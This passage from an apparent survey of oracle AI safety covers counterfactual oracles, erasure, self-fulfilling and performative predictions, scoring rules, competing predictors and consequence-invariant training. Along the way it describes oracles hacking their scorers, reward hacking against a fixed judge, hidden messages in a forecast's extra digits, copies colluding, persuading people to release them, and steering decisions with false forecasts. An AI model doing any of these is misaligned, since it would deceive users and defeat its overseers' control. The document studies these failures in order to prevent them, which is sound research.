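Armstrong and O'Rourke's argument requires a scoring program that the oracle cannot manipulate. A program that judges text is easier to manipulate than one that subtracts one number from another. One contest entry proposed having an oracle predict the most popular future posts on a research forum. A machine-learning model would score the predictions by their similarity to the real posts. The entry acknowledged that the oracle might write text that attacked this model, and that the developer would then need a simpler measure of similarity.

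Experiments on other designs support this concern. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* (2026), for example, when Kenton and colleagues trained a language model without a critic, it learned to write wrong solutions that a fixed judge accepted. A developer could avoid using a judge by having the oracle give a probability for each successive word, then scoring it by the logarithm of the probability it gave to the real text. This scoring needs only arithmetic, but it rewards the oracle for predicting exact wording as well as ideas.

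The source of the outcome needs protection too. Dai warns that a hostile government or AI system could gain control of it before the oracle is scored. An oracle that predicted the outcome accurately would then output whatever the hostile party was going to record, and people would read it in the present. For instance, users might ask the oracle to predict the message they would choose to send back from a week in the future. If a hostile AI took over during that week, it could write the message instead. Erasure doesn't prevent this, because the harmful content comes from the outcome and not from the oracle's influence on it.

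Commenters on *Contest* suggested predicting a private forum instead of a public one, forecasting only a short time ahead, and never using one oracle's forecast period to extend another's. One commenter pointed out that the hostile AI would also need a reason to write such a message. The erasure has already happened in its own world, so the message could only help it in a world where the erasure did not happen.

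### When people notice the erasure

A missing forecast can itself affect the outcome. If investors expect a forecast and see a blank screen, they may become nervous and sell. Suppose this reduces the company's profit from 6 to 5. The oracle will then learn to predict 5, which is neither the profit when nobody expects a forecast nor the profit after investors read one. Shared erasures could make the reaction stronger, because every forecast would disappear at once.

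This leak makes the answer less useful, but it does not reward manipulation as long as people react only to knowing that the answer was erased. If they can also see how long the hidden answer is or how long the oracle took to produce it, the answer can influence them. Using answers of a fixed length, released after a fixed delay, would prevent this.

Frequent erasures may make people react less, and a fixed substitute forecast would avoid the blank screen. Another contest entry hides the erasure. Its oracle chooses a warning and when users should receive it. An erased warning never arrives, but until the episode ends, users cannot tell whether it was erased or is not yet due. This design suits alarms better than forecasts that people expect at a set time.

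### Outcomes that prevent a score

Some outcomes would destroy the system that records them. If the developer discards episodes without a score, the oracle learns $\mathbb{E}[F \mid E, V]$, where $V$ is the event that the scoring system survives. Suppose a region has a 90% chance of no storm damage, a 9% chance of damage costing $10 million, and a 1% chance of damage costing $1 billion that also destroys the scoring system. The expected cost is $10.9 million, but the oracle learns to predict about $0.9 million.

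Two entries in *Contest* acknowledge this problem. One proposes asking an oracle to predict crimes so that the authorities can prevent them, and notes that the oracle could not predict a crime that disabled it or its training. The other proposes asking for future news articles, and warns that users might feel a false sense of security if the articles predict no disasters.

A commenter proposed scoring the oracle immediately as if an attack had succeeded, and correcting the score later if it had not. If $S(1,o)$ is the score after an attack and $S(0,o)$ is the score without one, the correction is $S(0,o) - S(1,o)$. The total score is then correct whether or not the system survives. The reply was that this might work for an oracle programmed to care about its reward, but not for one that learns by training. In every future where the trained network still exists, the correction has arrived,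 so the network never learns to predict a successful attack.

Backups help if someone can restore the network and enter the missing outcome, as after a fire in one data centre, but not after a disaster that leaves nobody to do so. The oracle can still give some warning if attacks sometimes fail. If there is a 10% chance of an attack and 40% of attacks succeed, it will learn to predict a failed attack with a probability of 6.25%, which is below the 10% chance of an attack but much better than zero.

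### Turner's objections

Dai originally wrote that reward hacking and self-fulfilling predictions could not happen if a secure program compared the oracle's output with an independent label. In a comment, AI safety researcher Alex Turner called this a large assumption. The program that calculates the error is a physical system in the same world as the oracle, so the oracle's output might affect it. Making the program very hard to hack would only recreate the problem of confining a dangerous AI, because the developer would still be running a system that "is looking for ways to hurt you".

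Dai replied that the system could store the answer with minimal processing and compare it with the label using a simple formula. They asked whether this would at least be much safer than reinforcement learning, or than producing labels after people have seen the answer.

Christiano replied differently, arguing that gradient descent does not optimise for hacking the scorer, because its updates leave out any effect the answer might have on the recorded outcome or the stored error. For an answer $o$ and a recorded outcome $f$, the squared error is $(o-f)^2$ and its gradient is $2(o-f)$, which treats $f$ as a fixed number. Reinforcement learning, by contrast, strengthens whatever earned a high reward, including a successful hack. Christiano accepted that an oracle that set its own error to zero would stop receiving updates, but noted that the same is true of any model that interferes with its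 training.

Christiano therefore saw Turner's worry as a problem of inner alignment, which means getting training to produce a model that pursues the intended objective. Dai at first thought the worry would be resolved if the model aimed to reduce the real difference between its answer and the label, instead of the recorded error. Dai then realised that such a model could reduce that difference by changing the label. The developer would need a model that acts as if it could not influence the label, even when it can. Dai called this a "rather unnatural kind of agent", doubted whether training could reliably produce one, and added a note to the essay about the change of mind.

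In the discussion of *Contest*, Christiano also questioned arguments based on incentives. Even if manipulation earns no reward, the trained model might still manipulate. Christiano would rather have an argument that training will find a model with the desired property. The same standard applies to Turner's objection, since even if a model could hack the scorer, training might not produce one that tries.

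### Self-fulfilling answers that training never rewarded

A very capable model could work out self-fulfilling answers without ever being rewarded for one. It might understand bank runs from its general knowledge and realise that people read most of its answers. If it had its own reason to influence those people, erasure would not remove that reason.

Random selection discourages manipulative answers, because the oracle cannot save them for when people will read them. But the correction may come late, and a single manipulative answer could do serious harm. At an erasure rate of 1%, people would read an average of 99 such answers before the system scored one, and at 0.1% they would read 999.

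Some kinds of influence would also barely worsen the oracle's score. Adding 0.0003 to a correct forecast of 6 raises the squared error by less than one ten-millionth, but the extra digits could carry a message. Two oracles might use such messages to help each other, for example by each describing an AI system that would reward the other. Rounding every forecast to the precision users need would remove most of the capacity for these messages.

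It is unclear whether training would produce a model with such motives. Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, suggested in reply to Dai that models which care about later episodes might be simpler, and so easier for training to find. Dai expected gradient descent to remove this tendency, because sacrificing accuracy now for an advantage later increases the present error. Hubinger replied that in reinforcement learning the discount factor applies only within an episode. When the boundary between episodes is unclear, as it often is in the real world, an agent might naturally keep planning past it. Dai thought this less likely for an oracle trained by supervised learning, which may have only one step per episode. He still concluded that it would be better to solve inner alignment in general than to rule out such failures one at a time.

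Rubi and Johannes think it plausible that training will by default produce an oracle that treats each question separately, but they know of no way to guarantee this. Even such an oracle might coordinate with copies of itself if it reasons that they will all make the same choice. During training, it could behave exactly like an oracle that ignores its copies, so developers could not tell the two apart by their scores.

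## Answering when people will act on the answer

A counterfactual oracle can be perfectly accurate and still mislead the person who consults it. It predicts what will happen if nobody reads its answer, but the user always intended to read it. Heitzig objects that the answer therefore doesn't describe the reader's actual situation. In the company example, the oracle forecasts a profit of 6, but publishing that forecast raises the profit to 7.8.

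Heitzig accepts that an oracle's answers will influence people, since people consult an oracle to act on what they learn. Heitzig thinks the danger is that several answers may each come true if announced, which leaves the oracle free to choose between them.

### Which questions the unread answer suits

Some questions are about what would happen if nobody heard the forecast. Suppose a flood will cause $10 million of damage if nobody prepares and $1 million if people do. A town that asks what will happen without a warning needs to hear $10 million, even though preparing will reduce the actual damage to $1 million. An oracle scored on the damage that occurs after publication could not rely on either figure, because a forecast of $10 million would prompt people to prepare and a forecast of $1 million might not.

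*Dissecting Performative Prediction* (Kehrenberg, Sanguino Bautiste and colleagues, 2026) describes US school districts that predict which students are unlikely to graduate and then give them extra help. The school wants to know who would fail without that help, so the system should predict what would happen if nobody read its answer. But to score such predictions, the school would have to withhold the help that depends on a prediction whenever the system erased it.

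Drivers need a travel time that will still be accurate after they act on it, so one that holds only if nobody hears it is of little use to them. If a navigation system tells everyone leaving a concert that a country road is fastest, the road may become so congested that it no longer is.

| Question | Does the unread answer help? |
|---|---|
| How much rain will fall tomorrow? | Yes, because the forecast does not affect the rain |
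| Which students will fail without extra help? | Yes, it is what the school wants to know |
| How long will this road take once other drivers see the forecast? | No |
| Which of two treatments should a patient get? | Only for the treatment doctors would choose without a forecast |
| Will this start-up succeed, if its investors read the answer? | Only as a starting point |

The answer also becomes less useful the more the hypothetical world differs from the real one. For example, Rubi and Johannes point out that people in a world without AI might still do useful research on AI safety, but would not produce good policies for delaying the deployment of advanced AI.

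### How people react to being predicted

People may change their behaviour merely because they believe that an AI has predicted it. *Faith in AI can narrow the futures individuals consider* (Naito and Shirado, 2026) tested this in four studies with 1,305 participants, using a version of Newcomb's paradox. Participants could take two boxes or only the second. The first always contained $1. The second contained $3 if an AI had predicted that the participant would take only that box, and nothing if it had predicted that they would take both. Participants knew that the contents were already fixed, but not what the AI had predicted. Taking both boxes therefore always paid $1 more than taking only the second.

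In the first study, 41% of participants gave up the sure dollar when they believed an AI had predicted their choice, compared with 26% when a random wheel had filled the box. In the second, 42% to 45% gave it up with an AI and 15% with a random device. Across these two studies, with 801 participants, the AI multiplied the odds of giving up the dollar by 3.39. It reduced earnings by 10.7% to 42.9%, depending on what the AI was assumed to predict. Participants who took one box and those who took both had similar beliefs about the AI's accuracy, so trust in the prediction does not by itself explain the choice.

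The third study described everyday situations. In one, an applicant chooses whether to accept an interview with a second company, but the first company has already made its decision by predicting whether the applicant would accept. People gave up the extra option in 27% of cases with an AI prediction, 37% with a prediction by human experts and 11% with no prediction, so the effect is not specific to AI.

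In the fourth study, 201 participants repeated the box task five times and saw the prediction after each round. When the AI always predicted that they would take both boxes, more and more of them did, and the AI's accuracy rose although its prediction never changed. Naito and Shirado describe this as a self-fulfilling prophecy. But the second box was always empty in this group, so participants who took only that box earned nothing and had a financial reason to switch. In the last round, 31% still took only that box.

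No AI really predicted anyone's behaviour in these experiments, and nobody saw a prediction before choosing, so the results do not show how strongly people follow a forecast they can read. They are still relevant to erasure, which hides a prediction's content but not its existence. If people react to a hidden prediction about themselves, as investors might react to a missing forecast, a counterfactual oracle will learn to predict that reaction.

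### Choosing from a short list of answers

Armstrong and O'Rourke also proposed a low-bandwidth oracle, whose answers people always read. The developer makes it safer by limiting what it can answer.

1. The developer writes a list $L$ of answers that they judge safe, such as "yes" and "no" or the names of some companies.
2. The oracle chooses one answer from the list, and people act on it.
3. The developer observes what happens and rewards the oracle, which ends the episode.

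For example, the oracle could name the company from a list $L$ whose shares will perform best over the next week. If that company finishes in place $r$, the reward is $(|L| - r)/(|L| - 1)$, which is 1 for the best company and 0 for the worst. For more general questions, the developer could estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones.

The oracle can still influence its score by making its own answer come true. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore recommend questions that are top answer preserving, which means that reading the answer does not change which answer is best. If $L$ includes a blank answer $\varnothing$ and $R(o')$ is the reward for answer $o'$, the condition is

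$$\arg\max_{o' \in L} \mathbb{E}[R(o') \mid o = \varnothing] = \arg\max_{o' \in L} \mathbb{E}[R(o')].$$

The left side is the answer that would fit best if the oracle gave a blank answer, and the right side is the answer that scores highest when people read it.

Suppose three companies' shares would rise by 5%, 4% and 1% if the oracle named none of them. If naming a company adds half a percentage point, the first company is still the only best answer, because naming the second would raise its return only to 4.5%. If naming a company adds 2 points, naming the second would raise its return to 6%, above the first company's 5%. The oracle would then earn the full reward for naming either one, and its choice would decide which company did best.

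The wrong-world objection doesn't apply when a question is top answer preserving, because a counterfactual oracle would give the same answer. But the developer has to know in advance that the question has this property.

The design can also handle questions with no obvious measure of success. Suppose a funder asks the oracle which research project on a list is the most promising. The funder could pay for the oracle's choice and for another project drawn at random, then reward the oracle according to how much better they judge its choice turned out.

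The developer gives up detail so that people can read every answer. Splitting a long answer between several oracles can be unsafe. Suppose messages of up to 5 bits are safe, and a developer asks two oracles for 5 bits each to choose among 1,024 answers. Each half may be harmless alone, but the full answer could persuade people to release both oracles. Armstrong and O'Rourke would allow splitting only if the developer can check, reward and shut down the first oracle before asking the second. The same problem arises if a single oracle optimizes for its total reward over many questions.

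### What scoring rules reward after publication

A developer who wants detailed forecasts could try to find a scoring rule that rewards accuracy even when people read the forecasts. In the bank-run example, an ordinary proper scoring rule rewarded exaggeration instead. Oesterheld and colleagues worked out how large the exaggeration can be.

Suppose a published forecast of 70% is accurate, and each extra point in the forecast raises the actual probability by 0.3 points. Under squared error, the best-scoring forecast is 85%, which raises the actual probability to only 74.5%. The expected penalty still falls from 0.21 to 0.201 because the outcome becomes more certain. For squared error and two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues' bound limits the error of the best-scoring forecast to the strength of the forecast's influence times its distance from 50%. Here the bound is $0.3 \times 35 = 10.5$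 points, which equals the forecast's actual error.

They also simulated 948 random cases with five possible outcomes. On average, the best-scoring forecast was 0.10 away from the probabilities it produced, measured as the square root of the summed squared differences.

For two outcomes, some proper scoring rules make this error as small as the developer likes, provided that the forecast's influence has a known limit. But under these rules, the penalty for a mistake varies enormously with the probability being forecast. A human expert might gain millions of dollars for accuracy near two thirds and a few cents near one half, and a model trained this way might learn little about probabilities near one half. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can make the error arbitrarily small for every possible influence of a given strength.

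Another approach is to keep retraining the model on the results of its last published forecast, as in the company example. Under suitable conditions, this leads to a forecast that stays accurate after publication. Each update treats the results as fixed, so training never rewards the model for choosing one such forecast over another. The starting forecast determines which one the model reaches. In the bank-run example, a forecast that starts at 50% would fall towards 10%, while one that starts at 70% would rise towards 90%. The oracle no longer chooses whether the bank is likely to fail, and no one else does either.

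Sometimes no single forecast stays accurate once people act on it. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of a hospital that provides extra care to patients whose predicted risk of death is above 70%. For one type of patient, the risk is 90% without extra care and 20% with it. Any forecast above 70% lowers the risk to 20%, and any other leaves it at 90%, so with repeated retraining the forecast would alternate between high and low. An oracle that maximised its score would predict exactly 70%, which is just low enough to prevent extra care, and the patients' risk would stay at 90%.

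Perdomo (2025), in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events*, proved that a developer can always efficiently find randomised forecasts that are accurate on average, however people react. The forecasts can also pass many other statistical tests that the developer chooses in advance. But such forecasts may be useless. The hospital's system could predict 70% for five patients in every seven and slightly more than 70% for the other two. The five would go untreated and face a 90% risk, while the other two would be treated and face a 20% risk. The average risk would be exactly 70%, so the forecasts would match the average outcome while hiding the effect of the treatment.

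Perdomo also shows that forecasts can match the outcomes they produce while explaining none of the variation in them. A different forecast might make the outcomes easier to predict, which Perdomo counts as better predictive performance. For an oracle that should not steer the world, making outcomes easier to predict would be a failure, so accuracy after publication cannot be the only requirement.

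### Separate forecasts for each action

If a forecast affects the outcome only through a decision, the oracle can forecast the outcome of each possible decision. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) illustrates this with Covid-19. Suppose a forecast of many cases leads to social distancing, which prevents them, while a forecast of few cases leads to no distancing, and cases rise. Either forecast will be wrong. But a forecast of many cases without distancing and few with it remains correct whatever the authorities decide.

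The forecast must affect the outcome only through the listed conditions. If people also stay at home because the forecast frightens them, the forecaster must list that reaction as a condition too. Boeken and colleagues proved that, when only the causal diagram is known, a correct forecast is guaranteed to exist only if the listed conditions block every path from the forecast to the outcome.

The oracle can still steer the decision by giving a false forecast for one option so that people reject it. Suppose a company can run one of two campaigns, which have a 50% and a 25% chance of success, and will choose the one with the better forecast. If the oracle reports both chances honestly, the company runs the first campaign, and the oracle's expected squared error is 0.25. If the oracle instead gives the first campaign a 20% chance and reports the second honestly, the company runs the second, and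 the expected error falls to about 0.19. The company never runs the first campaign, so nobody discovers that its forecast was false. Boeken and colleagues proved that ordinary proper scoring rules cannot prevent this kind of steering in general.

One remedy is to reward the oracle according to how well the decision turns out for the user. This gives the oracle an incentive to help the user make the best choice, but the developer has to specify what the user values. Another remedy is to choose the action at random often enough to test every forecast, which sometimes means knowingly choosing a bad action.

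Boeken and colleagues propose a third, which removes the reward for making the world more predictable. If an event has probability $p$ and the forecast is $f$, the expected squared error is $(p-f)^2 + p(1-p)$. The oracle can reduce the second term only by steering people towards predictable outcomes. A developer who observes $n$ outcomes after the same forecast and the same action can estimate the first term alone by

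$$(\hat p - f)^2 - \frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n-1},$$

where $\hat p$ is the share of cases in which the event occurred. The average penalty for an honest forecast is then zero for either campaign, so the oracle gains nothing by steering the company to the second. But it loses nothing either if it lies only about the campaign the company rejects. The method also needs at least two comparable outcomes, which a developer may not have for a question such as whether a particular bank will fail.

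### Setting predictors against each other

Hudson's joint scoring rules remove the incentive to steer decisions by making two or more predictors compete.

1. Each predictor forecasts the outcome of every available action.
2. The user finds the single most attractive forecast that any predictor has made and takes the corresponding action.
3. Once the outcome is known, each predictor receives its own score under a proper scoring rule, minus the average score of the others.

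If $n$ predictors compete and the user takes action $a$, which has true outcome probabilities $q_a$, predictor $i$ has an expected score of

$$S_i = s(p_{i,a}, q_a) - \frac{1}{n-1} \sum_{j \neq i} s(p_{j,a}, q_a),$$

where $p_{i,a}$ is its forecast and $s$ is a strictly proper scoring rule. The scores always add up to zero. Moving the user to a more predictable action raises everyone's original score, so it gives no predictor an advantage.

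Hudson's main theorem concerns equilibria, which are sets of forecasts where no predictor can gain by changing its own. Honest forecasts from every predictor form an equilibrium, and in every equilibrium the user takes the action they would most prefer if they knew the truth. The proof relies on every predictor having an expected score of zero in equilibrium, which rules out any set of forecasts where some predictor could earn a positive score by changing its own. If a predictor has made some action look better than the best action really is, the user will take an overrated action. Some predictor can then earn a positive score by reporting honestly on that action, without changing the decision. If instead a predictor has made the best action look worse than it is, another can earn a positive score by reporting honestly on it, because the user will then take that action.

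In the campaign example, suppose two predictors both give the first campaign a 20% chance. The company chooses the second campaign, and both predictors score zero. Either could gain by switching to the honest forecast of 50% for the first campaign. The company would then choose the first campaign, where the honest predictor's expected squared error is 0.25 and the other's is 0.34, so the honest predictor would score the difference, 0.09.

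Hudson also proved that no other kind of symmetric scoring rule, meaning one that does not depend on which outcomes the user likes, gives this guarantee. A developer therefore has to build in the competition.

The theorem assumes that all the predictors know the true probabilities, but in practice one might know something the others do not. The guarantee is also weaker for actions that the user does not take, since predictors gain nothing by lying about them but may not lose anything either. And the score cannot prevent predictors from cooperating if they have goals other than a high score, which is a particular concern if they are copies of one model.

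The list of actions also has to be detailed enough. A diner who asks only which restaurant to visit leaves the predictors some influence over what the diner orders. A more detailed list can be enormous, but Hudson shows that the user can search it by repeatedly comparing one half of the remaining actions with the other. With 1,024 actions, this takes ten comparisons.

Hudson tested the idea in a small simulated world with eight actions and eight outcomes. A randomly generated neural network determined the true probabilities, and a simulated user usually chose actions with attractive forecasts. Hudson designed the training so that the predictor could improve its score by influencing the user's choice. Without competition, the predictor became very accurate about the actions the user took, but its accuracy across all actions fell sharply after an initial rise, and the user's results stopped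 improving early. With competition, both kinds of accuracy rose and the user's results kept improving.

In another experiment, Hudson started with predictors that had already learned to steer the user. Competition between a model and an exact copy reduced this behaviour about as well as ordinary training that ignored the forecast's effect on the user's choice, because, Hudson explains, the two methods produce nearly identical updates. Competition between two slightly different forecasts from the same model worked faster and reduced the behaviour further. These experiments show that the method works when developers can simulate the whole problem, but they do not test it on real forecasts or with predictors that have substantially different information.

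### Reporting a set of probabilities

Heitzig's proposal is for questions where several answers would each come true if given. For example, a founder asks an oracle how likely her start-up is to succeed, and her investors will also read the answer. A confident answer would bring in money and effort, while a bleak one would discourage everyone. Suppose 0.1, 0.8 and 0.9 would each be correct if announced. An oracle that has to give one number must then choose between a probable failure and a probable success, with no basis in the question for choosing. Rubi and Johannes point out that asking it to choose the best answer for people would bring back the problem of giving an AI the right goals.

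Heitzig proposes that the oracle report a set of probabilities, determined by a rule fixed in advance. Requiring only that the actual probability lie in the announced set would still leave the oracle a choice, because the set containing only 0.1 and the set containing only 0.9 both meet this requirement. The set of all probabilities from 0 to 1 also meets it, but contains no information.

Heitzig's stronger condition takes into account that a reader may narrow the answer down. Someone who hears "between 0.1 and 0.4" may settle on 0.2 and act on that. Let $f(C)$ be the probability of success after the oracle announces the set $C$. The announced set must contain exactly the probabilities that can result when people act on the whole set or on any part of it:

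$$C = \{f(C') : C' \subseteq C\}.$$

The parts include the empty set, which stands for no answer, so every valid set contains $f(\varnothing)$, the baseline probability of success without an answer. By the Knaster–Tarski theorem, one valid set lies inside all the others, and the oracle reports that one. If announcements have no effect, that set contains only the ordinary forecast.

The answer is simpler if the oracle may report only intervals. Let $g(p)$ be the actual probability after the oracle announces the single number $p$. Heitzig mainly assumes that announcing a higher number never lowers the actual probability (monotonicity), and that announcing an interval never leads to a probability outside the range that announcing its individual numbers would produce. If $g$ is also continuous, the answer is the interval between the baseline and the number reached by applying $g$ repeatedly,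 starting at the baseline.

In Heitzig's example, the baseline is 0.4. Announcing 0.4 would lead to a probability of 0.31, announcing 0.31 would lead to 0.23, and the sequence continues through 0.17 and 0.14 towards 0.1. If the founder and her investors satisfy both assumptions, the oracle reports the interval from 0.1 to 0.4. With a baseline of 0.85, the sequence would rise to 0.9, and the interval would be from 0.85 to 0.9.

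The baseline is essentially what a counterfactual oracle would report, so the interval has the answer that would be correct if nobody read it at one end and a self-fulfilling answer at the other. In the company example, the same rule would give a profit between 6 and 10.5.

The founder would not learn from the interval between 0.1 and 0.4 that a confident forecast could have raised her chances to 0.9. Heitzig defends the omission by arguing that someone who starts from the baseline would never reach that outcome. An alternative rule gives an interval that includes the baseline and every single-number answer that would come true, which here runs from 0.1 to 0.9. This treats all the self-fulfilling answers alike but gives the founder much less information. A developer has to choose between the two rules before using the oracle.

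The assumptions also exclude some common cases. Heitzig considers a founder who finds wide ranges unsettling, which pulls her chances back towards 0.4. This breaks the second assumption. If the set need not be an interval, the smallest valid one then runs from 0.10 to about 0.26, with isolated points above that. Warnings break monotonicity, because a higher forecast can lead people to prevent the harm. If the hospital responded to the pair 20% and 90% as it would to one of the two numbers, that pair would be the smallest valid set. The pair would be correct, but separate forecasts with and without extra care would be far more helpful.

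Heitzig's rule removes the choice between valid answers, but the result still depends on the estimates that go into it. In the start-up example, a baseline of 0.79 gives an interval from 0.1 to 0.79, and a baseline of 0.81 gives one from 0.81 to 0.9. A small error or deliberate distortion could change the answer completely. Heitzig would use one network to predict how people react to possible announcements and a separate fixed procedure to search for the set, similar to the division in the Scientist AI proposal. The network would train only on the accuracy of its predictions, and no training signal would depend on which set the search selected.

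Occasional erasures could provide data about the baseline. The other estimates are harder to check, because the search depends on how people would react to many announcements that the oracle never makes. Heitzig leaves open how to estimate these reactions, and supports the proposal with proofs and worked examples rather than experiments.

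## Training a predictor only on past data

A developer can go further than protecting individual scores by training a predictor on a fixed set of past data and finishing before anyone acts on its answers. The developer then never trains or selects the system based on anything that happens after its outputs are used. Erasure, by contrast, hides some answers so that training can continue during use.

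The rule has to cover selection as well as training. A developer who picks the most successful of several systems can favor one that influences its own evaluation, even if training rewarded none of them for doing so.

### How selection can restore an incentive

In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) studied learners that can change their own future data. For example, a recommender scored on predicting clicks can raise its score by predicting better or by driving away users who are hard to predict. They call the incentive to influence the data hidden if doing so would raise the score but the training procedure does not teach the learner to do it. They built two small tests to find out which procedures keep the incentive hidden.

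In one test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers that both average zero, so predicting zero for each minimizes the expected squared error on the current step. Predicting more than 0.5 for the second number makes the first exactly zero on the next step. This adds at least 0.25 to the current expected error but removes the first number's variance from the next step's, so it reduces total error in the long run if that variance is large enough.

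In the other test, a learner plays a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move.

| Previous move | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defect | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperate | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting gains the learner half a point now but loses it a full point on the next step. The learner is trained only on immediate reward, so it should defect. If it cooperates, it has learned in training to give up immediate reward to improve its own future situation.

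Learners trained in the ordinary way passed both tests almost every time. Krueger and colleagues then added population-based training, which runs many learners side by side and regularly replaces the worst-scoring 20% with copies of the best. Learners in large populations often failed, even though each one still trained on the same immediate score.

Selection can favour cooperation because it compares results over more than one step. But learners failed even when selection followed every step. Krueger and colleagues suggest that selection also favours cooperation because a learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too. A steady cooperator scores 0 per step and a steady defector scores −0.5, so comparing learners favours cooperation even though defection is the better choice at each step.

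Myopic Q-learning could fail because of a similar correlation, even without selection between learners. It ended up mostly cooperating in 10 of 30 runs, but only from starting conditions the researchers had set up to make this possible. The cause resembles the confounding that makes DA-QL fail without its importance-sampling correction.

As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, which rotates the learners through separate copies of the environment. If a learner cooperates, the next learner in that copy gets the benefit. Swapping reduced failures to nearly the level of ordinary training in both tests and eliminated them for Q-learning. But with ten learners and selection after every step, up to 20% of moves were still cooperative.

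Swapping did not work in a simulated news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Showing an article increased a user's interest in similar ones, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. Population-based training made the recommender accurate sooner, but it also changed users' interests faster and further, and swapping had no significant effect on these changes. Krueger and colleagues think swapping is poorly suited to this setting because the copies diverge, and the best recommendations in one may be wrong in another.

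The researchers built these opportunities for influence into tiny simulated worlds, so the results do not show how often real systems would exploit them. But developers apply the same kind of selection when they choose between saved versions of a model based on how well each performs with users.

### The Scientist AI proposal

The Scientist AI is a proposed system that would predict events without pursuing goals of its own. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) suggested keeping its training objective independent of real-world interactions. The paper also suggested that the system could make predictions as if it did not exist or had no effect on the world. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) developed the first idea into a five-step procedure called consequence-invariant training,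 but let the predictor forecast the effects of its own answers.

1. A program converts every source into records. Measurements, proofs and the results of computations count as facts. Nearly everything else becomes a communication act, which records only that a certain person or organisation said something at a certain time.
2. The developer fixes the resulting dataset $D_n$.
3. Training moves the predictor $Q$ towards the Bayesian posterior $P_n(y \mid x) = P_0(y \mid x, D_n)$. This is the probability of a statement $y$, given a context $x$ and the dataset, that follows from a broad prior $P_0$ over explanations of the world.
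4. The developer chooses between checkpoints, the saved versions of the predictor, using only measures based on $D_n$.
5. People use the predictor behind a guardrail. The guardrail asks $Q$ how much releasing an answer would raise the chance of a specified harm, and withholds the answer if the increase reaches a limit.

Nothing observed after step 5 returns to the same training run. The first step is meant to keep the predictor from imitating people. If the data contain a false claim by the Flat Earth Society, the predictor has to explain why someone made the claim, but it can give the claim itself a very low probability.

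Consequence-invariant training still lets the predictor learn about consequences. In the bank-run example, training can penalise a wrong estimate of how customers would react to a forecast, because the past data and the prior imply an answer. It must not favour a predictor because its forecasts would cause a bank run, or even because they would prevent one. The guardrail is used to prevent harm, with explicit criteria that people can inspect.

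The predictor treats a published answer as an outside intervention, and no training signal may pass back through it. If several answers would each come true once published, the program around the predictor chooses among them by an explicit rule. Heitzig's set-valued answers would remove the need for that choice.

### Relabelling the future

Bengio and colleagues also give a mathematical definition of indifference to consequences. Let $\sigma$ be a relabelling of possible worlds that leaves the past unchanged and preserves the prior probability of every event. It might swap heads and tails in a future coin toss, along with everything that follows from the result. A predictor is consequence-invariant if, for every such relabelling,

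$$Q(y \mid x) = Q(\sigma y \mid \sigma x).$$

Let $\sigma Q$ be the predictor that answers each question as $Q$ would answer the relabelled one. A training objective $J$ is invariant if $J(\sigma Q) = J(Q)$, and a training process is invariant if it is as likely to turn $\sigma Q$ into $\sigma Q'$ as to turn $Q$ into $Q'$. An objective that rewarded predictors for making heads more likely would not be invariant, because swapping heads and tails would change which predictors it rewarded.

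The Bayesian posterior is invariant under relabelling. It is a ratio of prior probabilities, $P_0(y, x, D_n)/P_0(x, D_n)$, and a relabelling changes neither these probabilities nor the dataset, which lies in the past. A predictor that gives the same answer to every question is also invariant, so invariance does not imply accuracy. Bengio and colleagues require invariance only of the objective and the training process, because an untrained predictor will almost certainly make asymmetric errors.

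In an example that illustrates the definition, a point moves one step left or right along a line of whole numbers. The predictor announces the probability of a step to the right, and any number it announces between 25% and 75% becomes the true probability. The predictor can therefore steer the point while remaining perfectly accurate.

Suppose it steers towards position 3. It announces 75% whenever the point is to the left of 3, 25% whenever it is to the right, and 50% at 3 itself. The relevant relabelling is a mirror image that swaps left and right. A step to the right from position $z$ becomes a step to the left from $-z$, so an invariant predictor must satisfy

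$$Q(\text{right} \mid z) + Q(\text{right} \mid -z) = 1.$$

| Positions | Announcements when steering towards 3 | Sum | Allowed? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 and −4 | 25% and 75% | 100% | Yes |
| 3 and −3 | 50% and 75% | 125% | No |
| 1 and −1 | 75% and 75% | 150% | No |
| 0 and 0 | 75% and 75% | 150% | No |

The steering breaks the symmetry everywhere from −3 to 3, so no invariant predictor can bring the point to 3 from both sides. But an invariant predictor can steer towards 0, because mirroring leaves 0 in place. It can also steer towards 3 from positive positions, as long as it steers towards −3 from negative ones.

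More symmetries give more protection. If the point moves around a ring from a random starting position, every rotation is a valid relabelling, so an invariant predictor must give every position the same probability. Bengio and colleagues have not worked out how many useful symmetries a realistic description of the world would contain. If the past already determines a future event, no relabelling can move that event, so the condition does not constrain the prediction of it.

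Symmetric training also does not make steering rare. If the distribution of untrained predictors is symmetric as well, training is as likely to produce a predictor that steers towards 3 as one that steers towards −3, but both kinds could be common. A safety argument therefore needs a separate reason to expect dangerous predictors to be rare.

### The bound on dangerous predictors

Bengio and colleagues fix a harmful event $H$, such as the system escaping human oversight. They call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the log-odds of $H$ by more than a chosen threshold, compared with never answering. The log-odds are $\log(p/(1-p))$, where $p$ is the probability of $H$ under the posterior $P_n$.

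They then group predictors into bands with nearly equal training loss. Training obviously favours low-loss predictors, so the useful question is whether it favours dangerous ones over harmless ones with the same loss. At every training step,

$$P(\text{dangerous}) \le C_{\text{bad}} \times R_{\text{shell}}.$$

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest share of dangerous predictors in any band of random predictors, before training. Training can multiply the share within a band by at most $C_{\text{bad}}$. If at most one predictor in a billion were dangerous in each band before training, and training multiplied that share by at most 1,000, the probability of ending up with a dangerous predictor would be at most one in a million.

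By definition, the dangerous share of each band after training is at most $C_{\text{bad}} R_{\text{shell}}$. The overall probability is a weighted average of these shares, so it has the same bound. Showing that the two factors are small is harder than proving this bound.

| Claim | Support |
|---|---|
| The Bayesian posterior is consequence-invariant | Proof |
| The bound holds whenever a finite $C_{\text{bad}}$ exists | Proof |
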